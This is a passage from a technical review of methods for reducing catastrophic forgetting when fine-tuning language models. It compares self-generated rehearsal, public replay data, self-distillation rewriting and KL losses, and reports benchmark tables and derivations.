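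At the bottom of the table, dialogues from Llama-2-7B left the GSM8K score 15 points lower than adding no dialogues, so the wrong rehearsal data can be worse than none. Style may not be the reason, because Llama-2-7B solves only 23 per cent of GSM8K problems itself and its dialogues probably came from the everyday-life prompt. Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, but its text did not protect the GSM8K score, which suggests that the generator's ability also matters.

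In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether the dialogues work by repeating the tested skill. They had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, sort 2,000 of Llama-3-8B's dialogues by subject. It classed 45 as mathematics, 17 as logic and 38 as code, 5 per cent in all. They then removed every such dialogue from the rehearsal data, kept its size at 10,000 and trained again with LoRA. Llama-3-8B scored 73.7 on GSM8K without these dialogues and 74.2 with them. Qwen2.5-7B, for which 11 per cent of the dialogues fell into these classes, scored 82.3 without them and 82.1 with them.

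A model can keep most of its mathematical ability by rehearsing its own conversations, even if they contain no mathematics. Rehearsing mathematics problems worked less well. When Sun and colleagues mixed GSM8K's training problems into the new data, Llama-3-8B's score on the GSM8K test dropped sharply, then climbed slowly, and still hadn't recovered after 240 training steps. When they used the model's own dialogues instead, the score stayed almost flat. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, so the model first has to adapt to a different way of setting out an answer.

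### Eight public datasets and a larger model

Ding and Wang draw nearly the opposite conclusion about subject matter. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on medical questions mixed with general rehearsal data, and compared eight public datasets against instructions the model wrote itself. The table includes their full method, which uses a committee of three models, and the simple version that works like SA-SFT.

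| Rehearsal data | MMLU-PRO | IFEval | MATH, hardest level | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Own instructions, best of nine answers | 46.7 | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| Own instructions, own answers | 46.1 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Evol-Instruct (best public dataset) | 45.8 | 82.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| UltraChat | 45.2 | 81.6 | 20.3 | 37.8 |
| GenQA (worst public dataset) | 43.3 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 35.9 |

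The purely self-generated data tied with the best of the eight public datasets. That is still useful because a developer doesn't know beforehand which public dataset will work best. The eight averaged 37.5, and a poor choice lowered the score by up to 3 points.

Ding and Wang did not train the model on the medical questions alone, so it isn't clear how much it would have forgotten without rehearsal. It may have forgotten very little, because their learning rate was a tenth of the one Sun and colleagues used for full training. In that case, GenQA's low score would mean that GenQA itself damaged the model. Ding and Wang also claim better performance in the new domain but report no scores on medical questions.

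They attribute their success to the large share of mathematics, code and reasoning in the model's own instructions, and say that public datasets contain too little of these. Sun and colleagues removed this material and lost almost no performance. The removal experiment is better evidence because it changed only the subject matter, while the eight public datasets differ in many ways. However, school problems are easy for these models, and performance on the hardest level of MATH may depend more on rehearsing mathematics.

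### Is forgetting a drift in style?

Sun and colleagues attribute their results to what they call style-induced drift. New training data has its own format, phrasing and punctuation, and the optimiser makes large changes to the model's weights to match them. In their account, these changes damage the old skills but leave the underlying knowledge intact. Rehearsing text in the model's own style is supposed to make the changes smaller.

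The formal version rests on an assumption of separability. The gradient of the new task splits into two parts,

$$g_{\text{task}} \approx g_{\text{style}} + g_{\text{content}},$$

which lie in perpendicular subspaces of the weights. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data is self-generated, the combined gradient is

$$g_{\text{mix}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{task}} + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{self}}.$$

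Text the model generates is already in its own style, so $g_{\text{self}}$ should have almost no style component at the start. With equal amounts of new and generated data, $\varepsilon$ is one half, and the pressure towards the new style halves.

Sun and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that style can be separated from skill and knowledge. This is doubtful in the cases that matter, such as step-by-step solutions. Writing out the steps is a style, but it is also how a language model reaches the right number, so changing that style reduces the model's skill. Their proposed measure of style mismatch, the difference between the model's loss on the new data and its loss on pretraining text, has the same problem because both unfamiliar facts and unfamiliar phrasing raise it.

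The derivation also doesn't show that mixing weakens the style part of the task gradient while preserving the content part, as the paper claims, because the factor $1-\varepsilon$ multiplies both. The gradient from a model's own samples is close to zero in every direction at the start, so it can't restore the content part. At that point, mixing only scales down the whole task gradient.

Protection comes later, from the pull back towards the reference model, which resists any change in the model's predictions on the dialogues, in style or content. This is enough to explain the result with dialogues that contained no mathematics, if solving a school problem and answering an everyday question have a good deal in common, such as explaining one's reasoning before giving a conclusion. The experiment therefore rules out that the dialogues work mainly by repeating mathematics, but it doesn't establish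 that style is what they protect. Sun and colleagues say that forgetting probably has several causes and that their method addresses one of them.

### Short answers

A more specific explanation is that training on short answers makes the model give short answers to everything. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 factual questions, taken either from technical documents or from recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens. After fine-tuning, the median length of responses to IFEval instructions fell from 190 words to 20, and the median length of solutions to mathematics problems fell from 242 words to 42.

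Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests in which the model has to write its answer, but by 0.4 points on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answer options. On one reasoning test, the scoring program could find no answer in 45 per cent of responses, up from 6 per cent. The models seem to have kept most of their knowledge, as expected under the style account, but they no longer wrote out their working or followed the required format. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy.

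Several of the tasks in the SA-SFT experiments also have short answers, so the same thing may have happened there, but Sun and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

Shi and colleagues then tested more directly whether it matters who wrote the rehearsed answers. They took 9,600 general instructions, with answers, from a public collection. In one version the model rehearsed the collection's answers, and in another it rehearsed its own answers to the same instructions. Both versions used next-token loss, so the main difference was who had written the answers. Two further versions used KL loss, one on the model's own answers and one on texts sampled from the start token alone, the kind of text that Marek and colleagues use. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects. "Average decline" covers all five tests and counts any rise in a test's score as zero.

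| Rehearsal data | Loss | Average decline | IFEval | HumanEval+ (code) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | −44.9 | −30.5 | −0.4 |
| Texts from the start token | KL | 9.2 | −14.2 | −15.9 | −0.8 |
| Public instructions, public answers | Next-token | 7.5 | −7.4 | −10.9 | −5.3 |
| Public instructions, own answers | Next-token | 3.1 | −4.0 | −5.7 | −0.9 |
| Public instructions, own answers | KL | 2.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

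Using the model's own answers with the same instructions cut the average decline from 7.5 to 3.1 points. This is stronger evidence than swapping generators in the SA-SFT paper, which changed the questions as well as the answers. All versions learned the new facts about equally well.

Here too, length explains only part of the drop in scores. Models that rehearsed the public answers still wrote mathematics solutions of the original length but lost 4.3 points on the mathematics test, while models that rehearsed their own answers with the same loss function lost 0.3.

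The best method in this experiment is a hybrid that pairs public instructions with answers from the model. This avoids the doubtful step of having a chat model write the user's side of the conversation. But the instructions covered mathematics, code and instruction following, much like the tests, and the experiment did not check other abilities, such as safe behaviour.

### A gentler baseline

Some of the loss of older abilities in these experiments may come from the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B without any rehearsal and varied the learning rate and batch size. When the new task was calling software tools, a lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on that task but 9.27 points higher on a broad set of older abilities. When the new task was answering chemistry questions,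 choosing the settings by the new task alone raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 7.1.

Sun and colleagues used one learning rate for all their LoRA runs and another for all their full-training runs. Tuning those rates might greatly reduce forgetting even without rehearsal, so the experiments probably overestimate SA-SFT's lead over training on the tasks alone. This problem affects its lead over UltraChat less because both versions had the same settings.

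Careful settings aren't always enough, though. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model on questions from the American bar examination, the best compromise they found raised its score on the new task by 23.3 points but lowered its score on the older abilities by 9.9.

### The loss decides how much the source matters

All the experiments with public dialogues so far used next-token loss. Marek and colleagues compared next-token loss with KL loss when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog. For rehearsal data, they used either text the model generated from the start token or text from the public corpus of OLMo 3.

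Rehearsal with KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, and the public text worked as well as the model's own. With next-token loss, the public text caused more forgetting than no rehearsal, possibly because the model had to learn to imitate OLMo's documents as well as Verilog.

The choice of loss accounts for much of the disagreement over substitute data. UltraChat, GenQA and dialogues from Llama 2 all did worse than the model's own text under next-token loss, where it matters who wrote the text. With KL loss, a developer may be able to skip the generation step and use public documents. Shi and colleagues tried KL loss on the model's own answers but not on the public ones, so their experiment doesn't show whether KL loss would have closed the gap.

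KL loss still protects only the kind of text it is applied to. The three tests of science and general knowledge in the Verilog experiment are all multiple-choice, and multiple-choice scores hardly change even when a chat model has stopped answering properly. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, rehearsal from the start token kept MMLU within a point of its original score, but IFEval ended 14 points lower and coding 16 points lower. Rehearsing on documents seems to preserve a model's knowledge well but its behavior as an assistant poorly. Shi and colleagues borrowed only the sampling method and used their own training settings, so this isn't a full test of the recipe that Marek and colleagues propose.

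### A thousand public texts

*GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for substitute data, and it used only 1,000 texts. It drew them at random from SlimPajama, a public corpus modeled on the training data of the first Llama models, and replayed the same texts while Llama-3.1-8B learned 15 tasks one after another. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, not a chat model, so web text is close to what it was trained on.

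The researchers always applied next-token loss to the replayed texts, and in some versions they added a second loss. This was either a KL loss or a loss comparing the hidden state of the network's last layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its next-token probabilities, with the original model's. The hidden-state loss had two forms. The L2 loss penalises any difference between the two states, while the threshold loss allows some difference. For the threshold loss, the researchers computed the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each position in the list over the 1,000 texts, which gives three bands: below $m-\sigma$, between $m-\sigma$ and $m+\sigma$, and above $m+\sigma$. The loss is meant to penalise a value only when it leaves the band it was in originally.

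The table gives scores after the last task, averaged over three runs, with L2 and threshold losses at their default weight. The model scored 66.5 on MMLU before training on any of the tasks.

| Replay of 1,000 public texts | MMLU, full training | 15 tasks, full training | MMLU, LoRA | 15 tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| Next-token loss | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
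| With KL loss | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| With L2 loss | 55.0 | 67.5 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| With threshold loss | 55.4 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

With LoRA and the threshold loss, 1,000 public texts kept the MMLU score within 1.2 points of its original value through 15 tasks. In full training, they also nearly doubled the average score on the tasks, although none of the texts came from those tasks. The choice between the last two losses matters less than it appears from the table, because both scored 60.7 on MMLU when Zhang and colleagues raised their weights to 100 in full training.

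Here next-token loss on public text reduced forgetting, while in the Verilog experiment it made forgetting worse. The kind of model may explain the difference, because web documents resemble a base model's output more than a chat model's. The base model also had far more forgetting to prevent. Its MMLU score fell 28 points after fifteen tasks of full training without replay, so even a crude form of replay was likely to help.

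One result in these runs fits the view that some forgetting affects only the form of a model's answers. After full training on a task whose instructions didn't list the answer options, the model did much worse on two earlier tasks whose instructions did. Its scores on those two tasks recovered during later tasks that listed the options, without any rehearsal of the two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues did not try self-generated text, so *GeRe* doesn't show which source is better. They measured general ability only with MMLU, again scored by comparing answer options. This doesn't test whether 1,000 public documents would also keep a chat model answering at length and following instructions, and Shi and colleagues' results with start-token text suggest that they might not.

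## Self-distillation fine-tuning: rewriting the new answers

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) has the model reword each new answer before training on it, so that learning the task moves it less from its usual way of writing. Rehearsal leaves the new examples unchanged and adds old-style ones, which SDFT does not use. Shi and colleagues found that rehearsed answers protect a chat model better when the model wrote them itself, and SDFT applies the same idea to the new task.

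### From reference answer to training target

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The developer gives the model an instruction and the dataset's answer, labeled as a reference answer, and asks it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, the developer also tells the model that it is an expert and encourages it to think step by step.

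Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the dataset's answer and $f_0$ for the model before training. The model samples a rewrite $\tilde y \sim f_0(\cdot \mid x, y)$, and a program decides whether to use it:

$$y' = \begin{cases} \tilde y & \text{if } \tilde y \text{ and } y \text{ give the same final answer,} \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training then minimises the next-token loss $-\log f_\theta(y' \mid x)$. The reference answer is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to produce the rewrite from the question alone.

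Yang and colleagues give a school mathematics problem from GSM8K as an example. Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, and Tommy earns half as much as Lisa. How much more does Lisa earn than Tommy?

1. The dataset's answer has a line for each step (Lisa earned $30, Tommy earned $15, the difference is $15) and a last line with the answer, 15.
2. The model's rewrite does the same three calculations in running prose, without dollar signs, after a short phrase announcing the response.
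3. The program finds 15 at the end of both, so the rewrite replaces the original. If the rewrite had ended with 30, the program would have kept the original.
4. The model trains on the question and the rewrite.

The check compares only the final numbers. Tommy's earnings are also $15, so a rewrite that gave his earnings as the answer would pass. Open-ended answers have no final number to compare, so errors can get through. One rewrite printed in the paper explains how to take parts of a list in the programming language Python. It states that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, but `a[-2]` returns only the second-to-last element.

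The model writes its rewrites with the answer in the prompt, so, unlike rehearsal data, they don't come from the distribution it has when it sees only the question. The average update is therefore not zero at the start, and the model learns the gap between the two distributions. If every rewrite passes the check, training minimises the forward KL divergence from $f_0(\cdot \mid x, y)$ to $f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, by the same identity as for rehearsal. But SDFT only weakens the new task's push on the weights. Once they have moved, nothing in the loss restores the model's earlier behaviour on old prompts.

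### The first results, on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA on one dataset at a time. OpenFunctions trains a model to call software functions, and MagiCoder trains it to write programs, which the HumanEval test measures. The jailbreak column gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely when the researchers appended text to them designed to defeat its safeguards. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

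| Trained on | Method | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safe under jailbreak | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | Ordinary | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions | SDFT | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | SDFT | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
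| MagiCoder | Ordinary | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| MagiCoder | SDFT | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

After training on OpenFunctions, SDFT preserved all the abilities that ordinary tuning had damaged and learned the new task slightly better. The coding result is weaker than it looks, because the gap between 9.8 and 15.2 per cent on HumanEval is only nine of 164 problems. The win rate is stronger evidence, since it covers 805 instructions and ordinary tuning nearly halved it.

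SDFT gave only partial protection on the other two datasets. Ordinary tuning on MagiCoder nearly wiped out the model's ability to call functions, and SDFT preserved little of it. Ordinary tuning on GSM8K made the model much easier to jailbreak, and SDFT prevented only about a third of the loss in safety. With full training instead of LoRA, safety under jailbreak prompts fell to 37.3 per cent after ordinary tuning on GSM8K and 63.5 per cent after SDFT.

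SDFT also helped less on a newer model. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on OpenFunctions, its GSM8K score fell from 81.6 to 77.8 with ordinary tuning and to 79.5 with SDFT. Its HumanEval score fell from 59.8 to 54.3 with ordinary tuning and to 56.1 with SDFT. SDFT prevented less than half of the loss on each benchmark.

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the original answers with rewrites. As the share rose, the weights changed less, the model's responses stayed closer to those of the reference model, and scores on the older tests improved. This fits the idea that the model forgets because the original answers are far from its own distribution, but the rewrites also differ from the originals in length. In the published examples, the model expands a one-sentence answer into three explained points and adds a paragraph of explanation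 to a bare function call. Shi and colleagues showed that training on short answers makes chat models terse in everything, so SDFT may work partly by making the training answers longer.

Yang and colleagues compared SDFT only with ordinary fine-tuning and the starting model, not with real replay, substitute data or self-generated rehearsal, so we can't tell from their results whether rewriting the new answers preserves as much of the model's existing skill as replaying old ones.

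### Correcting the model's own attempts

SDFT writes its training data once, before training begins. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the same name to a method that generates new text throughout training, here called on-policy SDFT. It uses two copies of the model. The student receives only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher receives the question and a demonstration of a good answer, then computes its next-token probabilities at every position of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

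$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\phi$ the teacher and $c$ the demonstration. The teacher's weights $\phi$ are a slow-moving average of the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this reverse KL divergence, but report that the forward one worked best in practice.

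In the car-washing problem, suppose the student has written "Tommy earned $" and predicts "30" as the next token. The teacher has the solution in its prompt and predicts "15", so training corrects the student's prediction at that point. Where the two copies already agree, training changes almost nothing.

The method needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them with a demonstration. This is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the right call. The demonstration also moved the model's output distribution only about half as far from the starting model as ordinary fine-tuning did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26), which is more telling.

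Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the same model separately on each of three new tasks. "Older tests" is an average over six tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions.

| New task | Score | Before | Ordinary tuning | Ordinary tuning, then repair | On-policy SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | New task | 32.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| | Older tests | 65.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
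| Tool use | New task | 42.9 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| | Older tests | 65.5 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | New task | 30.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| | Older tests | 65.5 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 65.4 |

On-policy SDFT learned more, and its average score on earlier abilities fell by at most a point. But after the chemistry training, its score for following instructions (IFEval) fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a drop that gains in coding and common sense partly offset in the average. Ordinary tuning cut the same score to 35.3.

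The repair column shows the experiment most similar to rehearsal. After ordinary tuning, the researchers gave the damaged model general prompts and trained it to bring its answers closer to the original model's predictions, a procedure proposed by Thinking Machines. This recovered 6.8 of the 12.1 points lost after chemistry and 7.7 of the 9.5 lost after tool use. Rehearsal during the new training might have prevented more of the loss, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test it.

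They also chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task alone, which probably exaggerates how much forgetting ordinary tuning causes. Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on a similar tool-use task and greatly reduced forgetting just by training more gently.

On-policy SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary tuning and takes four times as long, because the student has to write an attempt for every example. On the tool-use task, it beat training on the teacher's finished answers, which is close to what SDFT does. Its performance relative to ordinary tuning varied with model size on the chemistry task, where it did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion.

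Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tested on-policy SDFT on four models and four new tasks, and in 14 of the 16 cases the model learned the new task less well than with ordinary tuning. The table shows the results for tool use, along with five older tests.

| Model | Tool use: before | Ordinary | On-policy SDFT | Older tests: before | Ordinary | On-policy SDFT |
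|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 |

The Llama model kept its older skills perfectly but got much worse at the task it was supposed to learn, so its retention score means little. Zhu and colleagues blame the student's attempts. These are often wrong in an unfamiliar subject, and the teacher then has to predict how a mistaken answer should continue. Their own method compares the same two distributions along the dataset's correct answer instead. With it, all four models learned tool use better than with ordinary tuning, but they usually kept less of their older skills than with on-policy SDFT. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may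 have tuned on-policy SDFT less carefully than its inventors did, though the inventors also found it weak on small models.

### New facts that overwrite their neighbours

Both kinds of SDFT were designed mainly for skills, and isolated facts are harder to protect. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied such facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using simple questions such as which city is a country's capital. They sorted the questions by whether the model Qwen2.5-1.5B always or never answered them correctly, then trained it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. They tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

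Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. It didn't fall when the researchers left out the new facts. Half of the training examples were facts the model already knew, so rehearsing 8,000 known facts with next-token loss did not protect the held-out ones.

Kaplan and colleagues then added what they call self-distillation, which involves no rewriting. They trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and continued training on both sets with an additional KL loss that kept the model's predictions on the training examples close to the copy's. Performance on the held-out facts now fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

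It may seem odd that a model can learn a fact while a KL loss pulls it towards a copy that doesn't know it. If the two losses have equal weight and the KL loss uses a temperature of 1, the best prediction is the average of the two targets. For a new answer $a$ to which the copy gives probability $p_a$, the model should give

$$q_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is enough to make the new answer the model's most probable one, while the remaining probability is divided in the same proportions as in the copy. Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact values but not the lower bound.

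To find out which old facts a model forgets, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the model lost 39 points on held-out facts after learning the realistic names, but at most 4 after learning the identifiers. A shortage of storage space can't easily explain this difference, because both sets contained the same number of facts.

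Forgetting also increased as the invented names became more like real ones. Using 10,000 places, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters. Forgetting was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the partly randomized names, and 10.3 points for the realistic names. The similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places, measured before training, increased in the same order.

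A simplified model of memory shows why overlap should matter. Suppose a network stores each fact by linking a vector $k$ for the subject to an output direction $u$ for the answer. Learning that place $j$ is in country $a$ then changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u \rangle \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. If Bergadena's vector resembles Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so the same lesson does less harm.

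Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the internal representations of held-out places drifted during training. Drift reached about 5 per cent in the first epoch in every condition. It then rose to about 11 per cent with realistic names and ordinary training, but stayed near 5 per cent with identifiers or with self-distillation. They conclude that the extra drift comes from overlap and that the KL loss suppresses it. This evidence is circumstantial, because representations can drift by the same amount in different ways. But an equally strong penalty on weight changes left forgetting near 10 points, which suggests that the KL loss helps by constraining predictions and not simply by limiting how much the weights change.

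The result also held for ordinary instruction data. When the same model trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its score on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation, which also made the model slightly better at following instructions. A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts could more simply train only the attention layers, which cut the fall to 0.9 points, though the model followed instructions less well.

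### Confident answers and weaker reasoning

A model that has the solution in its prompt has no reason to hesitate. This is a problem when its answers are used as training data, because the trained model will have to solve problems without the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. They gave it different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm".

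| Help in the prompt | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, the model expressed doubt roughly 5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 14, so its answers were more confident as well as shorter.

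They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided answers or 800 correct answers written with the solution at hand. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, its score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2 after training on the others. On MATH500, an easier test, it fell from 92.2 to 90.9 and 65.5, respectively. The second kind of training is close to SDFT, and every answer would have passed SDFT's check.

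On-policy training did not avoid the problem. A related method called SDPO lowered the model's AIME score by about 40 per cent when the teacher's prompt included the full solution. Removing the reasoning from that solution reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the model expressing less doubt, since a model that never writes "wait" has fewer chances to correct a mistake. To test this, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts, and added a penalty for using the ten words. Performance fell, though less than under SDPO. The penalty also shortened the answers, which left less room for reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

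This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who used on-policy SDFT to improve a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions. Their demonstrations contained no reasoning, yet the model's accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent and its answers became only 9 per cent shorter. Ordinary tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent. Bare answers give the teacher less help than full solutions do, so it still has to reason.

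The variety of the problems matters too. In the chemistry set used in several of these studies, the training and test questions fall into the same six types, so a short, confident routine works well. In mathematics, the test problems often require a new approach. Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems and found that SDPO learned quickly with 128 or fewer, but with 512 it fell behind reinforcement learning. Its scores on unfamiliar tests were worst when the training set was smallest.

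The best way to update the teacher also seems to differ. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results from a teacher that slowly followed the student, but Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates made the damage worse, because a more confident student produces an even more confident teacher.

### When the rewrite copies the reference

SDFT assumes that the model will put the reference answer into its own words. On hard problems it often can't, and it copies the reference instead. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang team behind *GeRe*) measured this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The share of tokens in the rewrites that the model would have given a probability below 40 per cent without the reference rose from 9.1 per cent on easy problems to 12.9 per cent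 on hard ones. Training on rewrites of the hardest problems lowered the model's accuracy.

Some of these unlikely tokens are the corrections the model needs to learn, while others are just the reference's phrasing. In one example, the model had to count the vertical asymptotes of a fraction. Without the reference, it set out the steps in its usual way and got the wrong number. With the reference in its prompt, it got the right number but repeated most of the reference solution word for word.

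Zhang and colleagues try to keep the corrections and drop the phrasing by choosing each token separately. One copy of the model has the reference solution in its prompt and generates a list of its six most likely next tokens. A second copy has only the question and the text so far. The program goes down the list and takes the first token that the second copy gives a probability above 20 per cent. If none qualifies, it takes the first copy's top choice, assuming that an unlikely token is then necessary for the solution. For example, if the first copy's two most likely opening tokens are "The" and "To", in that order, and the second copy gives them probabilities of 5 and 35 per cent, the answer begins with "To". Only answers with the right result go into training.

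Token selection lowered the share of unlikely tokens to about 4 per cent on both easy and hard problems, and it improved the trained models. On a test of short Python programs, Qwen3-4B scored 61.4 before training, 53.2 after SDFT and 63.2 with token selection. On competition mathematics, the scores were 63.0, 67.0 and 70.2. These scores are for the tasks the models trained on, however. Zhang and colleagues say their method preserves earlier knowledge better, but they don't report how the models did on unrelated skills after training.

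### Where rehearsal is still needed

Rewriting is a good first choice when the new dataset has reference answers, the model can already do part of the task, and the main danger is that short or oddly formatted answers will change how the model responds to other prompts. It requires one extra pass over the new data. It is riskier for difficult reasoning, where the developer should check the length of the rewrites against that of the model's unaided answers before training on the rewrites. Answers meant to teach new facts must still contain those facts after rewriting, so the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found is likely to remain.

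Rehearsal has the advantage for behaviour that the new data never exercises. The arithmetic problems in GSM8K contain no harmful requests, so however the model words its solutions, the loss doesn't measure whether it would still refuse such a request. Adding harmful requests with the reference model's own refusals would directly penalise the model for becoming less likely to refuse. General self-generated dialogues, as in SA-SFT, might include too few refusals to have the same effect.

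The two methods change different parts of the training data, so a developer can use both:

$$L = -\log f_\theta(y' \mid x) + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues combined rewriting with rehearsal. Kaplan and colleagues came closest. They applied their KL loss to 8,000 facts the model already knew as well as to the new ones, but they kept the dataset's answers instead of rewriting them. Combining the two methods might help less than the sum of their separate benefits, because both reduce the same drift away from the reference model. Rewriting would still leave less drift for the rehearsal term to correct, so a smaller rehearsal set might be enough.

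## Self-generated rehearsal during preference tuning

Preference tuning, the last stage in building a chat model, can also damage skills the model already has. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, it reduced this loss by replaying some of GPT-3's pretraining data. Developers without such data could replay the model's own text instead, but there is little evidence on how well this would work.

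### Two ways to train on preferences

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the goal of preference tuning as a single objective. The model $\pi_\theta$ answers a prompt $x$ with $y$, and a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how much people like the answer. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

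where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, frozen before preference tuning. The second part is the KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the answers closer to those of the reference model.

With reinforcement learning, the developer first trains a reward model on human comparisons. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting the size of each update.

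Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, set out the derivation. The objective above has an exact solution,

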